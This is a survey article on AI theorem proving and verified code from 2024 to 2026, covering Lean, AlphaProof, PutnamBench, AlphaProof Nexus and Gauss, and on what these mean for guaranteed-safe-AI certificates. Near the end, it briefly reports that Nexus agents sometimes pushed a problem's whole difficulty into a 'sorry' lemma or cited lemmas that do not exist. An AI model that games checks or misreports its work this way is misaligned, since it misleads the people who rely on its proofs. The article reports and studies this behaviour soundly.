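# AI Formal Mathematics and Verified Code, 2024 to 2026, and What They Show About AI-Written World Models and Safety Certificates

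## Proof checkers, program verifiers and what a safety guarantee requires

Formal mathematics is mathematics written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Formal verification applies the same method to software and machines. Engineers state precisely what a program or controller must do, and a tool checks a proof that it does so. Both fields stayed small for a long time because the proofs took specialists so much work. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems went from proving three olympiad problems to producing machine-checked proofs millions of lines long, and language models became able to write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct.

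Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to come with a checkable proof of safe behaviour, much as aircraft must be certified, and they expect AI to write most of the proof. How much the recent results help depends on what a checked proof establishes.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and which checks every step mechanically. Most of the AI results use Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. The short Lean file below concerns a water tank. Each time step adds an inflow d of between 0 and 1 units, and a valve drains 2 units whenever the level x is above 6. (Lean's type `Int` means whole numbers, and the sign ∧ means "and".)

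```lean
-- Definition: the level one step later
def nextLevel (x d : Int) : Int :=
  if x > 6 then x + d - 2 else x + d

-- Statement: two assumptions, then the claim
theorem stays_in_band (x d : Int)
    (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 7)      -- the level now is between 0 and 7
    (hd : 0 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 1) :    -- the inflow is between 0 and 1
    0 ≤ nextLevel x d ∧ nextLevel x d ≤ 7 := by
  -- Proof
  unfold nextLevel            -- replace the name by its definition
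  split                       -- two cases: valve open, valve shut
  · omega                     -- arithmetic settles the first case
  · omega                     -- and the second
```

Everything before `:= by` is definition and statement, and someone who wants to know what the theorem claims has to read only that part. The lines after it are the proof, written as tactics, which are commands that build a proof piece by piece. Some tactics are long and complicated programs (`omega` is a whole procedure for linear arithmetic), and they can have bugs. But a tactic's output is a proof term, a full derivation in Lean's core logic, and a much smaller program called the kernel then accepts or rejects that term. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms", so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. Rocq, the proof assistant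 known until recently as Coq, divides the work in the same way. Its documentation uses the name "de Bruijn criterion" for the rule that the trusted code should stay small and well delimited, however complex the system around it becomes.

Proof assistants suit AI well because the check is the same whether a mathematician, a search procedure or a language model produced the lines after `by`. An unreliable author does no harm as long as somebody runs the check.

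A proof also depends on axioms. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, one of which permits choosing an element from any nonempty collection. Users can add their own axioms, and Lean's *Axioms* chapter shows the danger with a two-line example that assumes a false statement and derives 2 = 5. The kernel accepts the proof because it follows correctly from the added axiom. Lean therefore tracks the axioms behind each theorem, and the command `#print axioms` lists them all, including those the theorem uses indirectly through other theorems.

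The placeholder `sorry` uses the same mechanism. A user who cannot yet prove a step writes `sorry` in its place, and Lean issues a warning and continues as though the step were proved. `sorry` relies on a special axiom, `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows. If `sorry` replaced the proof in the tank file, Lean would still accept the theorem, and it would also accept a false version with the final 7 changed to 3. In both cases, `#print axioms` would list `sorryAx` among the axioms used.

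How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. Lean's guidance on validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For everyday work, it is enough to see a double blue tick in the editor, which means that the kernel accepted the proof. The tick does not reveal a `sorry` hidden in an imported theorem, but printing the axioms does. Next, lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that code added without a kernel check. The strictest check uses comparator. The user writes the intended statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement.

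Even this assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox and the tool work, that no single bug affects all the checkers at once, and that a human wrote the right statement. Checking the proof does not test the last assumption. Suppose a typo in the tank file changed the assumption about inflow to `1 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 0`. No number satisfies this, so the theorem would be true of every tank but would give no information about any of them, and the same proof would still get its blue ticks. Lean's guidance therefore treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of a statement as separate questions, and the kernel checks only validity.

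Most Lean work builds on Mathlib, the community library of definitions and theorems, which Lean's own description puts at nearly two million lines. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems. The meaning of a statement that uses Mathlib depends on the library's definitions, so a careful reader has to check those definitions too. Re-checking the proofs takes very little computer time. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* compares checkers on an export of the whole library, 112 million lines in a low-level format, and the fastest checker finishes in 63 seconds.

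### Program verifiers

A formal specification is a precise logical statement of what a program or system must do. A program verifier tries to prove automatically that code meets its specification. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier in its compiler. Verus is a verifier for Rust, an existing language for low-level systems code. Both translate the code and its specification into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and pass these to the automatic solver Z3.

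The guide to Verus illustrates the routine with a function that doubles an 8-bit integer (−128 to 127) three times to multiply it by 8. Verus rejects the bare code because an input such as 100 would overflow at the first doubling. Verification succeeds once the programmer adds a precondition that the input is at least −16 and less than 16. A call with the input 20 now produces an error. Calling the function with 10 and asserting that the result is 80 also produces an error at first, although the assertion is true. This is because Verus checks each function separately, using only the specifications of other functions, and this function's specification doesn't yet describe its result. The assertion passes once the programmer adds a postcondition that the output equals 8 times the input.

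Loops also need an invariant, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. The programmer supplies this invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. In the Dafny manual's example, a search for the first zero in a linked list, the central invariant is that no zero occurs among the elements already passed. *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny* (Leino, 2017) explains that such an annotation reduces reasoning about the loop to reasoning about one arbitrary iteration. Similarly, the tank theorem covers a single step from any level between 0 and 7, and the claim about all future steps follows by induction.

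A Lean or Rocq file contains the proof, at least as a list of tactics, and the system turns it into a term that the kernel checks. Automation such as `omega` must also produce such a term. A Dafny or Verus file contains code, a specification and hints, but most of the proof never appears, so the user relies on the solver's result and on the translation that produced the formulas. This saves a lot of writing, but the user has to trust more software, and the solver sometimes fails to prove true statements. Proofs by induction, for example, usually need help from the programmer.

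Program verifiers also let programmers skip proofs, much as `sorry` does in Lean. The Verus command `assume` makes the solver accept a claim without proof, and after `assume(false)` it will confirm that 2 + 2 = 5. A programmer can also mark a function so that Verus uses its specification and ignores its body. Large projects do this for input and output, since verifying all the software a program touches is still infeasible. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that trusting a proof about a Lean program requires trust only in a kernel, while trusting the compiled program also requires trust in the compiler.

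Someone must still write the specification, which can be longer than the proof or the code. Among the small verified programs in *Verus* (Lattuada and colleagues, 2023), a lock that lets many readers or one writer use the same data took 200 lines of specification, 80 of proof and 145 of executable code, and the check ran in 4.4 seconds. A fragment of a memory allocator needed only 5 lines of specification and no proof. No solver can check that the lock's specification describes the intended lock, and if it doesn't, Verus will still verify code that matches it.

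### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

A verified program lives in a convenient world, since the rules of the programming language fix what each instruction does. A system that drives a car or runs a chemical plant has no such rulebook, so somebody has to write one. This is the starting point of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper of May 2024 whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and three components produce the guarantee:

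- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings and includes the uncertainty about this;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides an auditable guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The definition sets a condition for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges with more computation. The world model has the most demanding condition. It should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible it should over-approximate them conservatively. An over-approximation allows for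 everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model can over-approximate pedestrians by letting them walk or run in any direction at any speed up to a sprint. The model doesn't predict which path a pedestrian will take, but a car that is safe for every path the model allows is also safe for the real one.

The argument for going to this trouble is that testers can miss failures, and that test results apply to real use only if conditions there resemble those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users circumvented within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

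"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also grades versions of each component. The scale for world models runs from having none, through trained black-box simulators and causal models that human experts audit in full, to models formally proven to be sound abstractions of physical law. A black-box simulator can be very accurate without giving an auditor anything to inspect, so a learned predictor counts as a world model for a guarantee only if it is explicit enough to reason about.

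### The tank, with the right inflow and the wrong one

The tank is a small example with all three components. Its level x can now be any real number, and it holds 10 units. The world model is the update rule, with the inflow d anywhere in [0, 1]. The safety specification is that x stays in [0, 10]. The system to verify is the valve, which drains 2 units whenever x is above 6. The claim is that the band [0, 7] is an invariant, and the proof has two cases.

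- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 6, the valve is shut. The next level is x + d, which is at least 0 and at most 6 + 1 = 7.
- If 6 < x ≤ 7, the valve is open. The next level is x + d − 2, which is more than 4 and at most 7 + 1 − 2 = 6.

Either way the level ends in [0, 7]. A tank that starts in this band therefore never leaves it, and since the band lies inside [0, 10], the tank never overflows. The band and the two cases together make up a safety certificate: a checkable object showing that a system meets a safety specification, relative to a world model. (The full range [0, 10] passes the same test. The narrower band also shows that the top 3 units stay empty.)

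Suppose a storm raises the real inflow to 5 when the level is exactly 6. The valve is shut at that level, so one step later the level is 6 + 5 = 11 and the tank has overflowed. The proof is still valid, and Lean would still accept it, but it applies only to tanks with an inflow of at most 1.

Conservative over-approximation would have helped, up to a point. An engineer who expects an inflow of at most 1 unit could write 2 into the model, and the design would still pass, with [0, 8] as the invariant. An engineer who wrote 5 would find that no proof exists, because the safety claim is false. Moving the valve's threshold would not help, since a valve that drains 2 cannot keep up with a steady inflow of 5. A valve that drains 5 whenever the level is above 5 would work, with [0, 10] as the invariant. An accurate bound therefore reveals the hazard through a failed proof, and the design then needs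 a larger valve. But the engineer has to know from some other source that an inflow of 5 is possible, because the mathematics does not supply that number.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model this well. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. On the first point, they give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy proved safe over those steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is correct, but the bound falls quickly as steps accumulate. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, it is about 37 percent after a thousand steps. The value of ε, like the inflow limit, has to come from evidence about the world.

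They also want world models that people can monitor while the system runs. For self-driving cars, they propose monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and trigger a backup if an assumption is about to fail. Such a monitor has to predict the failure. In the tank example, a meter that registers the inflow of 5 only as it arrives sounds the alarm when the tank is already overflowing.

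### Four tasks

The example contains four separate pieces of work, and success at one says little about the others.

| Task | In the tank | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prove | Derive the given statement that one step from [0, 7] ends in [0, 7] | The proof has a gap, and the kernel rejects it |
| Specify | Decide that "safe" means a level in [0, 10] | The drained water floods a cellar, which the specification never mentions |
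| Model | Write down the update rule and the limit on inflow | The inflow reaches 5 |
| Certify | Find a band that works for this valve and tie it to the valve as built | Nobody finds a band, or the installed valve opens at 9 instead of 6 |

Proving and certifying look alike here because the tank is so simple. The statement in the Lean file included the band from the start, but someone certifying a controller has to find it, and plausible guesses can fail. For example, [0, 5] is well inside the safe range, but an inflow of 1 when the level is 5 takes the level out of that interval. If the controller is a neural network instead of a one-line rule, finding an invariant can take most of the effort.

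The tasks also differ in how their failures are found. A kernel rejects a broken proof immediately, which makes proving an easy skill to train and score by machine. A wrong specification or world model can pass every mechanical check, and finding the error takes a person who knows what the system is for or, in the tank example, a measurement of the real inflow. Systems engineers have long distinguished verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) repeat the distinction in *Singapore Consensus*, their survey of research priorities for AI safety. It covers part of the problem but has no separate place for the world model, which was the source of the error in the tank example.

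At the start of 2024, even the first task was mostly manual. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that year that guaranteeing relatively simple properties of software was still very burdensome because it took highly specialised labour. They also judged that existing models for translating mathematical text into formal language were not yet good enough to start the training loop they had in mind, in which a translator and a prover would improve each other.

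## Competition problems and theorem-proving benchmarks

Two months after that judgement, in July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a system that searches for proofs in Lean. Its translator and prover did help to train each other. It learned mostly from its own attempts, using the result of Lean's check on each one as the training signal. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes the method.

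### From a million problems to eighty million Lean statements

AlphaProof descends from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries moves, receives a reward based on the outcome, and adjusts itself to make successful moves more likely. A board game always starts from the same position, so AlphaZero could generate all its practice by playing against itself. A prover needs many different statements to practise on, but people had formalised only a tiny fraction of the problems written in ordinary language.

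DeepMind built an autoformalizer, a version of its language model Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to translate problems into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then retranslated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and a version of AlphaProof that used little compute tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the correct one. Translations that passed went into the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The finished model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

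The team measured the autoformalizer's accuracy on 50 olympiad problems and 50 from the Putnam competition, an annual mathematics exam for undergraduates. The autoformalizer gave one final translation of each problem, after filtering its drafts by majority vote, syntax checks and quick attempts at proof and disproof. A panel of about three Lean experts inside DeepMind judged the translations and accepted 60 percent for the olympiad and 64 percent for the Putnam. Within the olympiad set, the rate was 81.3 percent for algebra and 33.3 percent for combinatorics. With only 50 problems in each set, the overall figures could easily be off by ten points.

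Many of the 80 million statements must therefore misstate the problems they came from. This does little harm in training, because the model can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and Lean checks the attempt just as reliably.

### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game. The position consists of the available facts and open goals that Lean displays during a proof, and each move is a tactic. The player loses one point per tactic, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, only the longest branch counts towards the penalty, which favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

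A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes in the position and produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. DeepMind first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position with the tactic a human author used there.

The network's first suggestion often fails, so AlphaProof explores many lines in a tree whose branches are tactics. Each pass starts at the original statement and works its way down. In position s, it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

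Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1)

N(s,a) counts earlier visits to tactic a, and the sum runs over every tactic b in that position. π is the probability the network assigns to a tactic, τ is a constant that flattens these probabilities, and c(s) is a weight that grows slowly with visits. Q estimates how close the proof is to completion. If a route needs T more steps, Q is γ^(T−1), and Hubert and colleagues give γ as 0.99 in their supplement. A route that needs one more step scores 1, and one that needs eleven scores about 0.90. The second term shrinks with every visit to a tactic, so the search returns to tactics it has tried less often.

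When the search reaches a leaf of the tree, the network proposes new tactics, and Lean runs them and rejects the invalid ones. The search then uses the estimate for the new position to update the values along the path. If several subgoals are open, the search favours the one that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them.

The main training phase repeats this search across the 80 million statements. AlphaProof tries to prove a statement half the time and to disprove it the other half. The scheduler favours statements that AlphaProof solves on only some attempts, and it allows longer searches after failures. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, and the system discards failed attempts. The improved network then guides the next searches. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. The translations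 took about another 100,000 TPU-days.

During the search, AlphaProof temporarily closes unfinished subgoals with a private axiom that works much like `sorryAx`. The team therefore rechecks every finished proof in standard Lean and confirms that it depends only on the three usual axioms. Some of these proofs are very short. For Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad, an inequality in four variables, AlphaProof applied the weighted arithmetic-geometric mean inequality and proved the rest with `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic, using five hints.

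### Training on a single hard problem

When search alone fails, AlphaProof can train further on the specific problem. Gemini writes variants of the Lean statement, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Promising variants are used to generate more, for up to fifteen rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem together, using the same reinforcement learning, and what it learns from the easier variants can help it solve the original.

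Test-time training solved more problems than search alone but used far more compute. On 258 historical olympiad problems outside geometry, 12 TPU-hours of search per problem solved 43.7 percent, and 500 TPU-days of test-time training per problem solved 58.3 percent. Combinatorics remained hard even with test-time training, which solved 20.3 percent of those problems, compared with 72.6 percent in algebra and 75.7 percent in number theory.

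*NanoProof* (2026), a paper on a prover that used far less computation than AlphaProof, puts AlphaProof's total at about 302,000 TPU-days. That total includes 122,000 TPU-days of test-time training on a benchmark of 244 problems, so it overstates the computation used to build the system.

### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. DeepMind froze AlphaProof's settings before the 2024 problems came out.

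| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2 to 3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2 to 3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2 to 3 days |

Two mathematicians with olympiad gold medals, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four solutions by the official rules and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42 points, a high silver. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), gold started at 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest that year.

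Geometry needed a separate system because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts used in olympiad geometry. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine for geometric deduction. For Problem 4 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it proposed an extra point that created several pairs of similar triangles, from which the result followed. It solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version.

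DeepMind's experts translated the five other problems into Lean by hand, starting as soon as the organisers released them, but they could not translate Problem 5 on the first day. The judges had agreed to this because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve formally stated problems. In a side experiment, the autoformalizer correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved.

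AlphaProof had to complete part of some problem statements itself. These problems ask the contestant to find something, such as all functions with a certain property, and the experts left the placeholder `sorry` where the answer belonged. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each such problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98 percent for Problem 2, but only 7 percent for Problem 6.

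### Gold in ordinary language

At the 2025 olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think achieved a gold-level score and OpenAI's system a similar one, according to the blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO*. Both wrote their solutions in ordinary language instead of Lean. Such systems need no translator, but human experts must check their arguments, as Aarhus University notes in an article on DeepMind's later work.

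Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, and Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, worked on the 2025 problems in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the systems that did well in competition mathematics after AlphaProof, and explains that Aristotle plans a proof separately from writing its formal details. Research papers have been harder for Aristotle. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that it ran for tens of hours on each of two papers about Erdős problems and failed to formalise either. This is weak evidence about Aristotle's ability, because the developers of a competing system ran the test.

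### Which benchmarks still separate provers

Most comparisons use miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems stated in Lean, and PutnamBench, which has 672 Lean problems from past Putnam exams. Hubert and colleagues compared AlphaProof with two open provers from 2025 on miniF2F and on 189 PutnamBench problems that they had kept out of training.

| System | Computation per problem | miniF2F | PutnamBench subset |
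|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | not given | 80.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | not given | 88.9% | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, search only | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 56.1% |

The miniF2F column is only a rough comparison, because AlphaProof's scores come from a corrected version of the benchmark. Even so, in 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 looked close to AlphaProof on miniF2F's school problems but was far behind on the undergraduate benchmark.

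By October 2026, scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench could no longer rank the leading systems. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) leaves out miniF2F because modern models nearly always solve its problems. Their system solves 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which they describe as all the solvable ones. Two other systems do as well, so PutnamBench is now mainly useful for comparing how cheaply systems solve the problems.

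The h1 system uses a general language model instead of a specially trained prover. The model edits a Lean file and receives the compiler's errors and the remaining goals after each edit. When it submits a proof, a separate checker compares the file with the original statement. If the checker rejects the proof, the model summarises its progress and failed ideas, then continues until it succeeds or reaches its spending limit.

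Using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of about $1.08 each. AlphaProof's 500 TPU-days per problem come to roughly $26,000 at the chip prices that Tsoukalas and colleagues give. The comparison is loose, since AlphaProof's figure covers only a subset of the problems and the newer DeepSeek model may have been trained on published solutions to old exams. Even so, substantial corrections for these differences would not close the gap.

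Recent contests reduce the risk that a system has already seen published solutions. Using GPT-5.2, h1 solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam exam. It spent $81.52 on one problem for which an earlier system, Numina, had needed a special team of cooperating agents and a budget of $1,000. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, while AlphaProof had solved three at the 2024 olympiad. For the 2026 problems, h1 worked from formal statements that the company Axiom Math had prepared.

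Harder collections still leave room for improvement. The best h1 results are 90 of 100 on FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams, and 14 of 23 on FormalQualBench, whose theorems are at a similar level. On a sample of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, h1 solved 78 and AlphaProof solved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, run in h1, also solved 50, at an estimated cost of 30 cents or less per problem.

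### AlphaProof Nexus on open problems

DeepMind's 2026 system, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted open problems, whereas contest problems have known solutions. Accounts of the system usually report that it resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Tsoukalas and colleagues confirm both figures, but how the totals of 353 and 492 were reached needs explanation.

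An online catalogue lists over 1,200 problems by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The team ran Nexus on all 353 formal statements of these problems that were available in early February 2026 in Formal Conjectures, a public library of open problems in Lean that DeepMind maintains. The team therefore did not pick easy targets, though the volunteers who wrote the statements presumably started with problems that suit Lean. The nine successes cover seven problem numbers, because two problems have separate entries for their parts. For Problem 12, the answer to the second part implies the answer to the first. The entry for Problem 26 is a generalisation that Erdős never posed.

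The first part of Problem 12, open since 1970, was to find an infinite set of whole numbers in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. The set also had to contain at least c√N of the numbers up to N, for some constant c > 0. Nexus built such a set from widely separated blocks.

- Within a block, all the numbers lie within 10 percent of one another. The sum of two numbers larger than a is therefore more than 2a and at most 2.2a, so it cannot be a multiple of a.
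- Each block has its own odd prime F, which divides every number in the block, while numbers in later blocks leave remainder 1 on division by F. If a is in the block and at least one of the two larger numbers is in a later block, their sum leaves remainder 1 or 2. F does not divide it, so a cannot either.

The proof also shows that the blocks are large enough to reach the required density. A minor change to the construction in the original paper would also have answered the question, though this became known only after DeepMind released the result. The 56 years the problem stayed open are little indication of how hard it was.

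The team began with 2,649 open OEIS conjectures and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. A Lean upgrade removed eight, leaving 492. Gemini also wrote the Lean statements. Human reviewers found that 44 of the proved conjectures were correctly formalised and previously unproven. The success rate of about 9 percent therefore applies to conjectures that a model picked partly because they seemed provable.

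Nexus is a group of language-model agents that edit unfinished Lean proofs in which `sorry` marks the gaps. An agent can send a gap to AlphaProof, which may return a proof, a disproof or nothing. Lean does not score partial progress, so other agents rank the drafts by plausibility, and the search continues from the better ones.

The team later tested how much of the full system the nine problems needed. A basic agent, with only Gemini 3.1 Pro and feedback from Lean, solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems but roughly half as cost-efficient on most of the others. AlphaProof alone, using search without test-time training, and agents built on smaller Gemini models solved none. This fits the h1 results, in which a strong general model needed little more than Lean's feedback. But the test covered only problems that the full system had already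 solved, so it does not show how the basic agent would have done on all 353.

Inference cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the 344 searches that failed. In a sample of those failures, the agents often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words and had `sorry` for a proof. Others relied on lemmas that they described as known results from the literature but that did not exist. A human referee might have accepted such a citation, but Nexus's final check rejects any proof that still contains a `sorry`.

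### Where the statements come from

Except when they fill in olympiad answers, all these provers start from a Lean statement written by a person or another program, and the statements are often wrong. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F before using it. Some of its statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions, the same fault as the mistyped inflow in the tank file. Moalla and colleagues report that h1 produced a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved two decades ago. The disproof was possible because the Lean version lacked a hypothesis.

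Nexus ran into subtler cases. Two Erdős problems concern the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. Nexus found proofs under one meaning, which led to a clarification of both problems, and it then solved the clarified versions too. Another problem, from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, is whether two spaces of functions coincide. Nexus settled it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the complex-valued version. The team formalised the candidate, and Nexus proved that it was a counterexample.

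So provers can help find wrong statements, especially when the mistake makes a statement false or suspiciously easy to prove. They don't expose a wrong statement this way if it is about as hard to prove as the right one. For the OEIS conjectures, Nexus first had to prove that each Lean definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. This check catches many wrong definitions, but it does not test whether the formal conjecture matches what its author meant.

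*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, each of which a system must prove or disprove. One problem asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. A question like this has to be turned into statements before a system can prove or disprove anything. Mathematicians already knew that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark could include one conjecture for each value.

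The provers also depend on existing definitions. Nexus did best in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is mature, and Hubert and colleagues say AlphaProof's problems fall within a fixed library of concepts. Somebody would have to write the definitions for a chemical plant or a road junction before a prover could work on one.

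## Formalizing known mathematics at large scale

Since 2025, AI systems have also been writing definitions that Mathlib lacks while translating whole theories from papers and books. This is autoformalization on a much larger scale than translating contest problems. Mathematicians had already accepted the results, so the projects test translation and organisation, not discovery.

### Why a theory is harder to translate than a problem

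Advanced definitions depend on long chains of simpler ones. Before language models could help, Kevin Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin defined one modern object, the perfectoid space, in Lean. To do so, they had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions and 30,000 connections between them, according to Hartnett in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future*. They could do little with the result because Lean still lacked the mathematics needed to ask interesting questions about perfectoid spaces.

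Definitions also have to fit together. Suppose one author's definition of a graph lets a point have an edge to itself, and another's forbids it. Both files pass the kernel, but nobody can use a theorem from one in the other without first proving how the definitions relate. Agents working in parallel run into this problem easily. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe agents that formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, so none can build on another's version. They also warn that if a statement departs from its source, every proof that uses it inherits the error.

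A definition can be correct but awkward for later work, a problem that doesn't arise when translating a single contest problem. *Prove2Me* states one lemma about graphs and matrices in Lean for any relation between points, instead of using Mathlib's existing type for graphs, because a later proof has to apply the lemma to parts of a hypercube.

### Gauss and the human blueprints

The first large results came from projects that people had already planned in detail. In September 2025, the start-up Math Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had finished a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and bounds the error. Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set this as a challenge in January 2024. Gauss wrote roughly 25,000 lines in about three weeks, and mathematicians supplied the plan and guidance.

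Gauss next worked on sphere packing, the question of how densely identical spheres can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016 and, with collaborators, for 24 dimensions soon afterwards. The project to formalise her work began in 2024, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*. The team followed her original paper and later calculations by Seewoo Lee, according to the project's page, *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean*. It also wrote a blueprint, a document that breaks a proof into small lemmas and records which depend on which.

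In early 2026, Gauss filled in the missing proofs. *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious*, a Live Science column by the mathematician Kit Yates, reports that Gauss finished the eight-dimensional case in days, when the human contributors had expected the remaining work to take months. The 24-dimensional case followed soon after.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the original team kept working on a good version of the eight-dimensional proof and found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than it was worth. The team threw the code away and started again, still with plenty of help from AI. The seven authors are experienced formalizers, and they accuse Math Inc. of trying to hijack the project. Their main point, which does not depend on that accusation, is that the formal version was valuable only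 if other people could use it, because nobody had seriously doubted the theorem.

### Prove2Me and the dependency graph

People who formalise a large proof together often share a set of files and mark the gaps with `sorry`. With many agents, this becomes slow because a change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and chaotic because agents editing the same files get in one another's way.

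Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University, stores each theorem statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can edit a statement after publication. A proof may import other statements, including unproved ones, and Chen and colleagues call a proof that does so a proof-sketch.

Their running example is a theorem about the n-dimensional hypercube, whose corners are the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. Two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in one place. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners includes one with at least √n neighbours in the set. The sketch rests mainly on three lemmas:

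- A certain symmetric matrix has a row and a column for each corner, with entries of 1 or −1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Its eigenvalues are √n and −√n, and each occurs 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
- If someone deletes rows and the matching columns of a symmetric N × N matrix until m of each remain, the largest eigenvalue of what is left is at least the (N − m + 1)-th largest eigenvalue of the original.
- If a matrix of this kind describes a graph, some point of the graph has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

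Here N is 2ⁿ and m is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so N − m + 1 is 2ⁿ⁻¹. The eigenvalue in that position is the last one equal to √n, and the third lemma then gives the corner.

Lean can accept this argument before anyone has proved the lemmas. Each lemma becomes a separate task that an agent can work on without loading the rest of the proof. Once every lemma has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved. In this project, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that lacked a boundary condition. A second agent disproved the lemma, the first agent added the condition, and the corrected version completed that branch.

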